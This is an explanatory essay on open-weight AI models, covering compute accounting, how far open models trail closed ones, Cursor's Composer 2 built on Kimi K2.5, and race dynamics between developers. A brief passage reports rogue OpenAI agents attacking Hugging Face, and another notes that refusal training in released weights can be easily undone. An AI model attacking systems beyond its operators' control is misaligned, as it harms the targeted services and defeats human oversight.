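# Open-weight AI models, arms-race dynamics, and whether pretrained open models need their own rules

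## What an open-weight model is, and who releases them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are numbers adjusted during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, has billions or trillions of them. The weights and a fairly short program that does the arithmetic make up the working model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, which makes those models closed. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Nvidia and many others have released open-weight models.

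Critics of releasing model weights argue that each release lets others, including rivals, benefit from the computing its developer put into training. They say this contributes to a race in which companies and states hurry or cut precautions for fear that someone else will get ahead. Some add that rules binding only some competitors could make the race worse. Defenders cite privacy, cheaper research and independence from a few suppliers. Lawmakers must decide whether general AI rules cover these models well enough or whether the models need a separate mechanism.

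### Training, and how to count it

Developers build a model in stages. Pretraining comes first and usually costs the most. An algorithm runs trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights so that later predictions are slightly more accurate. Most of the model's general abilities come from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less computation. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a published model on contracts. The published model is called the base model, and the firm's version is a derivative. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only those outputs, so a rival can distil a closed model too.

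The unit of training effort is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters at work on each token and D the number of training tokens. The six stands for about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how the weight should change. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

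Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network to process each token. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 22 tokens for each of the 671 billion. Those figures imply 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, which is less than a tenth of Meta's figure and agrees with the estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models.

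Some laws impose duties above a set amount of training computation, called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times that much. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, all strong open models when they were released, each used between 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Its estimate for the closed GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

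### What a downloader gets

Open source means more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, also asks AI developers to disclose how they assembled their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included this information. People who download these models can run them and train them further, but can't rebuild them from scratch.

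Licences also differ. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 came with standard software licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution. The licence for Amazon's Ergo restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Terms like these matter to a company with a legal department, but they don't technically prevent anyone from violating them.

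Open weights differ more sharply from access through an API (application programming interface), where the customer sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the developer's or a cloud partner's machines, and only the answer comes back. The developer can monitor traffic, block certain requests, ban a user, fix a weakness or shut the service down. In June 2026 a US export order forced Anthropic to stop serving its model Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. According to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), a Japanese article on Mozilla's report, the service became unavailable to everyone, including Americans, because telling nationalities apart in real time proved too hard.

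No such order could have switched off a model already on other people's computers. Three properties make the difference, and most of the argument over separate rules turns on them:

- Anyone who holds the weights can copy them without limit.
- The developer cannot recall them.
- A holder can change the model without the developer's knowledge.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the loss of control over released weights permanent. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that monitoring, filters and user bans all depend on controlling access, and that someone with the weights can often easily undo the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

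The same freedom can help defenders. When rogue OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff tried to get help from closed frontier models, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face then turned to GLM, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk.

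A large model is easy to copy but expensive to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each they would fill 2.8 terabytes, and RedMonk considers the model impractical to run on local hardware. Running a model this large requires buying or renting many specialised chips, which is beyond most of the public but within reach of many companies and every sizeable government.

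### Who has released weights

Researchers commonly published model weights in the 2010s. OpenAI departed from this practice in 2019, when it withheld GPT-2 out of concern about spam and offensive output, then released it nine months later. It kept its next model, GPT-3, closed. Meta brought open weights back to the front of the field with the first Llama in February 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a test called WeirdML, found that Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, roughly matched GPT-4, which had come out more than a year earlier.

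In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company from Hangzhou, published R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the technique four months earlier with o1-preview. After R1's release, Nvidia had the largest single-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history.

Chinese laboratories at first built many of their models on Llama. Meinhardt and colleagues report that by September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been among China's most vocal advocates of closed models, started publishing weights in June 2025. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between rival answers, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model in December 2025, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released in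 August.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 later that year. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July.

American companies also release open models, but mostly smaller ones. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original open model from the United States had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese one always had at least 754 billion, according to Hugging Face data cited in the Chinese news report *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (华尔街见闻, 2026). The American exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, with 952 billion.

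Meta has been the least consistent. It kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026, then in August announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, under a permissive licence. When RedMonk wrote its essay, Meta had not yet released the promised Glimmer weights. Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, by RedMonk's count, while American developers have often taken a hundred days or more. The main European developer of open-weight models is the French company Mistral, whose current flagship is Mistral Large 4.

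The newest entrant is Amazon. At its annual cloud conference in 2025, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said of open-weight models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." At the next conference, on 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active on each token. It presented the model partly as a domestic alternative for customers who expect the US government to restrict Chinese models. Amazon also rents out Ergo through its cloud and has designed a chip to run it faster, so the release may contradict Garman's remark less than it appears to. Nvidia, which profits whenever anyone runs a model on its hardware, plans to extend its Nemotron family.

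Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max, the flagship model it launched on 16 November, only through an API, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). China is now proposing export licences for its most advanced models, so Chinese developers may not keep releasing large open-weight models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the closed model that a new open model matches and count back to the closed model's release date.

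Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or 8 index points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. The test is lenient, since an open model counts as level if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of resampled comparisons. If Epoch AI instead requires the open model to have the higher score, the average lag for 2026 rises from four months to six.

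AISI's July 2026 study measured only hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes dozens of steps, and GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

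The longest estimate comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which uses item response theory, a method from exam design. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. In May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. It scored 800 on CAISI's scale, against 1260 for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about fourteen times higher.

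The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rates it level overall with GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. On cyber tasks, CAISI found it level with Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and AISI's short tasks gave the same result.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. CAISI's eight-month and six-month results are for two different models, and GLM-5.2 was the newer one. GLM-5.2's cyber figure differs from its overall figure because a model can be closer to the frontier in one field than in another.

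The choice of benchmarks matters more. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with closed models only two months old. CAISI fixed its suite in advance and included tests that have never been public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautioned that private tests may make open models look worse than they are, because testers often reach them through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

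AISI and CAISI compare release dates, so they measure each open model when it is newest. Epoch averages over every day, including the weeks when open developers had released nothing new. This averaging should lengthen Epoch's figure, while its lenient test shortens it. Nobody outside the leading companies can measure those companies' unreleased models.

A lag of 4 to 8 months is a fair summary for the first half of 2026, and the upper part of that range looks more credible for difficult or unfamiliar work. Later results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are consistent with this, with a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks (October 2026) and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture (September 2026). Hugging Face's autumn survey gives 2 to 5 months, but that figure comes from a composite leaderboard, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

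There is no official estimate of Kimi K3's lag in months. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. All these measurements predate November 2026, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released new closed flagship models.

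### Who uses them

The most quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to models from many companies. Open-weight models handled about a third of its tokens by late 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026), and more than half by the middle of 2026, according to @IT. In the week to 3 December 2026, Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of tokens and American ones for 19%, according to CNBC, as cited in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). That last count groups laboratories by country and does not show whether their weights are open.

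OpenRouter is also unrepresentative of the market, because it misses everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini directly and its customers have chosen to shop around between models. Open models lead there in tokens but not in requests, as Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* notes, citing Mozilla's data. By app downloads, a broader measure, American models held 81% of the market in the third quarter of 2026. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 51% of teams working with open models had put them into production, compared with 63% of those working with closed ones.

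Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date. Those with more than 100 billion, the giant models that worry governments, account for 1%. But download counts don't show how much a model is used. A single downloaded copy of a large model may sit unused or become the base for a company's whole product line, and Qwen models alone have more than 170,000 published derivatives.

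## How computing power adds up when models are reused

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model pays only for its own training, but the finished model also contains the training that the original developer paid for. Cumulative compute counts both. If a base model took B FLOP and later developers added a₁, a₂ and so on, each starting from the weights that the previous one released, the newest model has a cumulative compute of

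C = B + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

If a law firm further trains an open-weight model using a thousandth of the computing power that went into the base model, it supplies only about 0.1% of the total, and the other 99.9% comes from the base model's training. A company that adds as much computing power as the base model used supplies half of the total.

The formula applies when each model is built on the previous one, but in most reuse, many developers modify the same base model separately. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published Qwen derivatives in August 2026. Suppose a thousand developers each add 1% to the training compute, B, of the same base model. Together they use 10B, but each of their models has received only 1.01B, and none has received the combined 11B. One developer might train the model on contract law and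 another on Vietnamese. Running all thousand models side by side gets more work done, but it doesn't make any one of them more capable.

A developer can partly recombine the branches by using several specialised models as teachers for a new one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a 2018 experiment in which a reinforcement-learning agent with several specialist teachers ended up performing 42% better than an agent that learned from scratch. However, this method requires paying for a new training run.

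Computation also adds up when several organisations pool their machines to train one model jointly. They can share files privately, so they don't need open weights, but they do need a common plan and machines that exchange updates throughout the run. For some of the work, the machines can be far apart. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, an American maker of AI coding software, trained a model with a trillion parameters while clusters in the United States and Europe generated the practice attempts. Those clusters had no direct connection to the main training cluster, and after each step they downloaded only the changes to the weights, which came to a few gigabytes. Cursor directed the whole effort, whereas the makers of the many Qwen derivatives work without central direction.

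### Composer 2 and its Kimi base

Calculating a model's cumulative compute requires knowing which earlier models it was built from, and developers don't always disclose this. When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't mention the model it had started from. The public found out because a developer intercepted the software's traffic and saw a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, and its co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that the company should have disclosed this, according to VentureBeat.

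Cursor first continued pretraining the model on a large data set made up mostly of code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the same coding task several times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. VentureBeat and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) both report this figure. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead reports a quarter "of the pretraining", which would make the base's share of the total smaller, because the total also includes reinforcement learning. The first version is more credible because Cursor uses the same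 kind of figure for its next model, Composer 2.5, putting its own additional training at 85% of the compute.

Let B be the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. If B is a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, then the total is 4B and Cursor added 3B. If an equivalent model would have needed 4B from scratch, the open base saved Cursor a quarter of the compute. Matthew Barnett, in an Epoch AI article that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, measures the benefit of recycling as the compute a model would have needed from scratch divided by the compute its developer itself used. For Composer 2, that ratio is 4B/3B, or 1.33.

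A quarter is more likely too low than too high. Moonshot also paid for staff, data and failed experiments, which Cursor benefited from but which aren't included in the final model's FLOP count. The figure could still be too high, since a model that only writes code may not need everything in a general base model.

Epoch AI estimates B at 4.2 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total for Composer 2 would then be 1.7 to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold even though its base was below it. Cursor's contribution alone would exceed the threshold. These numbers are rough, partly because reinforcement learning uses computation to generate attempts as well as to adjust weights, and it is unclear from Robinson's statement how Cursor counted the two.

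Kimi K2.5 was itself made by continuing to pretrain an earlier open model, Kimi K2 (Willison, 2026). According to the blog Build Fast with AI, Cursor's chart for Composer 2.5 attributes 7.5% of the compute to Kimi K2, 7.5% to the further training that produced Kimi K2.5, and 85% to Cursor. Dividing B by 0.15 gives a total of about 6.7B. The Composer 2 row below assumes that Robinson's figure of one quarter covered both Kimi models.

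| Model | Kimi K2 | Added for Kimi K2.5 | Added by Cursor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 0.5B | 0.5B | 3B | 4B |
| Composer 2.5 | 0.5B | 0.5B | 5.7B | 6.7B |

The two rows don't add up to one bigger model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the new model as built on the same Kimi checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) as the old one. If that means Cursor started again from Kimi K2.5, the 3B it spent on Composer 2 is not in Composer 2.5's weights, and only the lessons, the data and the training software carried over.

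The extra 3B of compute improved coding scores by amounts that vary widely between tests. On CursorBench, which Cursor assembled from its own engineers' coding sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, close to the 63.9 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Cursor measured 65.1 for Kimi K2.5 and 73.7 for Composer 2, but Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5 is 73.0, which would leave almost no gain. On Terminal-Bench, Cursor measured a rise from 47.3 to 61.7, while Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5 is 50.8. Composer 2 should do best on CursorBench because Cursor trained it in the same software environment that the test uses. Sanger also told Bloomberg that Composer 2 can't write poems or help with taxes, so it isn't equivalent to a general model trained with four times the compute of Kimi K2.5.

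### Fine-tuning and the 15% mark

Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the computing power used in pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%, according to research that Pistillo and Villalobos cite. The operations are the same as in pretraining, and only the amount and the choice of data differ. A small amount of fine-tuning usually brings out or redirects abilities that the base model already has. With enough computing power, fine-tuning amounts to continued pretraining, and Pistillo and Villalobos try to calculate where that happens.

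They start from the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022 after training many language models of different sizes. It relates a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to the computation used in training. In the simplified form that Pistillo and Villalobos use, loss is proportional to C^(−0.15). They put the random variation in loss at about 1%, so a fall of 2% is the smallest they can be 95% confident is real. The increase in compute needed for a 2% fall is

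0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more than the original training. They round this up to 15% and propose that regulators should count fine-tuning towards a compute threshold once it passes that mark.

The 15% figure marks the point at which an average improvement in predicting text becomes large enough to detect, but nothing special happens to a model there. The figure was derived from a law about pretraining, not from fine-tuning experiments. Narrow skills can improve with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos show that fine-tuning raised the test scores of three model families, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, with under 10% of the original compute. They also mention UL2R, a training method that reportedly produced drastic gains on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

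So the 15% mark is useful for separating ordinary customisation from industrial-scale retraining, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular derivative has acquired a dangerous skill. Composer 2 is far above the mark, because Cursor added computing power equal to 300% of the base model's.

### Distillation and other ways of reusing a model

In distillation, a developer runs a large set of prompts through a teacher model, records the answers, and trains a student model to predict them token by token. A developer that has the teacher's weights can extract more from each example. It can see the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, and can train the student to match all of those probabilities instead of only predicting the token that appears in the answer. API customers usually get only the text. The US government has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American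 models.

The teacher can be the same model with better information. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor found places where the model had made a specific mistake, such as calling a tool that didn't exist. Cursor inserted a hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to produce those probabilities without the hint.

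Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to as little as about a tenth. They count distillation as reuse, along with two reinforcement learning techniques. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new one, which may eventually outperform them. In reincarnation, developers use an earlier agent's training to give a new agent a head start.

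The evidence for the tenfold figure is mixed. Orca, a student of ChatGPT and GPT-4, took a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, the 2018 language model BERT. MiniMA took a fiftieth of the compute of the Llama model that taught it. These figures compare students with their teachers, but distillation saves compute only if a model of the same quality would have needed more compute without a teacher. The paper makes one direct comparison of that kind, using data from a 2023 study of distillation. The best distilled models needed 60% less compute than undistilled models of equal performance, a 2.5-fold reduction.

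The reinforcement-learning results compare like with like, and some show savings of about tenfold. A kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.6 times fewer steps. Reincarnation reduced training by a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 when the goal was to surpass it. Those agents were very different from today's language models, but if the pattern holds for language models, reuse helps followers catch up far more than it helps anyone get ahead.

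Cumulative compute also leaves out the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. It counts earlier training only when a model builds on the resulting weights, and a student doesn't build on its teacher's weights. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher that it never releases, distil it into a student using 10^25 FLOP, and release the student with a cumulative compute of only 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Muse Glimmer is likewise a distilled version of a closed model, Muse Spark.

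A developer can also enlarge a trained model through model expansion. It copies the model's weights into part of a larger one, fills the rest with new weights, sometimes derived from the old ones, and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving in computing power at 20% to 76%. The highest figure is for DeiT-B, an image classifier. For language models, the results they list run from about 22% for GPT-2 Medium to 60% for a small GPT. Every model they name is from an earlier generation and thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

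Pistillo and Villalobos caution that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure savings in compute, and they call for more precise ones. Cursor's figures are newer and concern a model of commercial size, but they cover only the compute each party contributed, not how much compute a model of the same quality would have needed without the Kimi base.

### New ability from old weights

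A model may become more capable after its release, because people later invent better ways of training and using it. Nesov (2024) raised this possibility in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, soon after OpenAI introduced o1-preview. He wrote that open models such as Llama 3.1 405B didn't seem capable of dangerous reasoning, but that this apparent inability might be misleading, because o1 had shown that further training could teach a GPT-4-level model to reason at length.

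Critics of open release claim that anyone could now turn Llama 3.1 405B into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on about 1,000 examples, and that this was impossible when Meta released the model in July 2024. If so, tests before release can't establish that an open model is safe, because someone may later invent a method that makes it dangerous.

The 1,000 examples come from *s1*, in which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on questions chosen to be difficult, varied and well made, each with a written-out chain of reasoning. They also controlled how long the model reasoned. When it tried to stop early, their software added the word "Wait", and it carried on, often correcting a mistake. The model beat o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Making it reason longer raised its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, from 50% to 57%.

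The model, however, was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A follow-up, s1.1, also used Qwen models, in several sizes, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Llama 3.1 405B is nearly thirteen times the size of the 32B Qwen, and a different company trained it on different data. The experiment therefore makes the claim about Llama plausible but doesn't test it. The Qwen models also gained knowledge from the examples, which contained reasoning generated by models that could already reason. Google's Gemini generated it for the original set, and DeepSeek-R1 generated it for s1.1.

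If the claim is right, it's a problem for anyone who wants to regulate by compute. Suppose each example has 10,000 tokens and training goes through the set five times. Under the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Meta used about 300,000 times as much compute for the original training. Fine-tuning might therefore make the model much more useful on hard problems while barely increasing its cumulative compute.

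Researchers disagree about whether such training adds ability. Some argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find. One test is to let the model try each task many times and count the tasks it solves at least once. If training only improves its choices, its average score should rise while this count stays flat. In Composer 2's training both rose, and Cursor concluded that the model had learned to solve problems it previously couldn't. This is one company's evidence about its own product, but it suggests that enough added training can give a model abilities its base lacked.

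A user can also get better results from old weights, without changing them, by using more computation for each answer. The simplest method is to generate many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per request can substitute for roughly 100 times as much training, after which the gains usually level off. The gains continue further in mathematics and coding, partly because software can check which answer is right. This method helps an attacker with a few valuable targets more than it helps a company with millions of customers, because every request needs the extra computation.

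### Why a free base rarely puts its user ahead

Old models take a lot of computation to run for what they deliver. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token, so it needs about 810 billion operations to predict one, compared with 64 billion for Kimi K2.5. A reasoning version of Llama would therefore need almost thirteen times as much computation as Kimi K2.5 for an answer of the same length, and the difference adds up because reasoning models write long chains of tokens before they answer. Someone could build it, but few people would have a reason to use it while better open models are available.

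Older training compute is also worth less, because developers have since learned to get more out of each FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took roughly seven to nine times as many FLOP to train as Kimi K2.5, yet Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing candidate base models on coding knowledge, prediction of Cursor's own code and efficiency in use. Cumulative compute doesn't account for this improvement, so it is a fair way to compare models of the same generation but is misleading for models several years apart.

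A derivative model becomes outdated as its base does. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 two months after Composer 2.5 came out, but Cursor cannot transfer its 5.7B of training from Composer 2.5 to K3 and would have to repeat it. Xu and colleagues identify a related obstacle to switching in their economic model of the industry. Companies learn the strengths and failures of the model family they work with, and some of that experience is no longer useful after they switch. Users of open models may therefore stay with an old base longer than its quality justifies.

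Further training also brings diminishing returns. Under the simplified Chinchilla law, each doubling of a model's compute lowers its loss by about 10%. For a base model trained with compute B, the first doubling requires adding B, the second another 2B, and the third another 4B. Cursor saw the same pattern during its continued pretraining, when the model's error on Cursor's own code fell in proportion to the logarithm of the compute.

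The blogger Scott Alexander thinks these limits make open weights less alarming than people once expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he recalls opposing OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed anyone with the model could become their own frontier laboratory. He writes that people with an open model today "can use it but not improve upon it", and that closed models have stayed about six months ahead.

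This is not literally true, since Moonshot improved on Kimi K2 and Cursor improved on Kimi K2.5. By Cursor's own figures, Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 80.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench it tied with Opus 4.7 but trailed GPT-5.5 by 13 percentage points. A company building on open weights had matched the leading closed models in some areas of coding.

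Alexander's argument is stronger if he means the general frontier. Training GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a company trying to reach that total from Kimi K2.5 would start with only 6% to 9% of it. Open weights therefore save a smaller share of the total compute for developers trying to overtake the leaders than for those content to stay behind them. The absolute saving is the same for both, and a head start may still matter to a company that has never trained a large model.

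Cursor's plans fit this account. In May 2026 it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The two companies are combining their data and methods and using the Colossus 2 data centre, with ten times more total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the total is about 67B, of which Kimi K2.5 would have supplied 1.5%.

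## Whether open release makes developers race

A free base model helps a company catch up more than it helps it get ahead, and the leading companies may speed up once others start catching up. Whether this is an arms race depends on why they speed up. In an arms race in the strict sense, each side builds up because the other has, and its own build-up gives the other a reason to continue, as when two navies keep ordering battleships in response to each other's orders.

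Commercial competition can look much like an arms race. Two airlines competing for passengers react to each other by matching fares, but the result is cheaper flights. Competition between AI companies becomes a dangerous race when fear of falling behind makes them skip precautions they would otherwise take. A technology can also spread without any rival reacting, as when a hospital fine-tunes an open model to summarise patients' notes.

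To show that an open release caused a race, one has to find a rival that moved faster or took fewer precautions than it would have if the developer had kept the weights private.

### A model of a race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so taking precautions slows a team down.

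The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The variable e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, which is then roughly its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's success, or s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

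s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity at 0.8, a lead of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75%.

The teams could reach that result in small steps. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and starts with complete safety. The second team can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8, so the leader cuts its own safety a little, the second team cuts again, and they continue until the leader reaches 0.25. The second team would then need a safety level below 0.05 to overtake. It values the leader's success at 0.2 of its own, so a 5% chance of succeeding itself is worth no more to it than a 25% chance of the leader succeeding. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet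 effect. It is an arms race in the strict sense because each team cuts safety in response to the other.

They also worked out the average risk over all the capabilities that the teams might happen to have. For µ = 1 and e = 0.8, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 38% | 75% |
| Only their own capability | 63% | 80% |
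| Everyone's capability | 59% | 79% |

More teams mean more risk in all three rows. When every team's capability is known, risk rises because the top two teams tend to be closer in a larger field. With µ = 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. More teams do not add risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

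Knowledge of capabilities also increases the risk, which is always lowest when no team knows how capable any team is. An open release lets rivals measure exactly how good a model is, but they can also measure a closed model through its API. Rivals don't learn what a company is still training in either case.

### When open release shrinks the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* doesn't discuss model weights, so applying it to open release requires further assumptions. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9 and the second team's is 0.3, and someone publishes a model that brings anyone who uses it up to 0.7. The leader gains nothing, the second team gains 0.4, and the lead falls from 0.6 to 0.2, as in the example above.

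This works only if the published model is better than what the second team already has. If the second team is at 0.7 and the published model brings its users up to 0.5, teams below 0.5 gain, but the leader's lead over the second team stays the same. The competition between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2026 looks more like this example. The best open models are months behind the closed frontier, so none of the three would gain much by building on one. The answer can change if the teams are countries, since Chinese laboratories built many of their early models on Llama.

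For open release to make developers race, the published model must also help its users build the next one. Capability in the formula means the ability to finish first, and a downloaded model provides only part of that ability. Even a strong open base supplies only a small share of the computation that a frontier model needs, and it doesn't come with the hardware to do the rest.

The formula takes two other assumptions from the original model. The first is that precautions slow a developer down. A company that can run its safety tests while it prepares a product for sale has less reason to drop them when its lead shrinks. The second is that the race has a single finish, after which nothing can change the result. AI companies now release new models every few months, and one that falls behind in spring may be ahead again by autumn. A company that expects another chance is under less pressure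 to take risks. The formula therefore describes today's product launches less well than a future in which one laboratory thinks it is about to build something decisive.

### Bostrom's case for and against openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom applied similar reasoning to openness, by which he mostly meant the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front.

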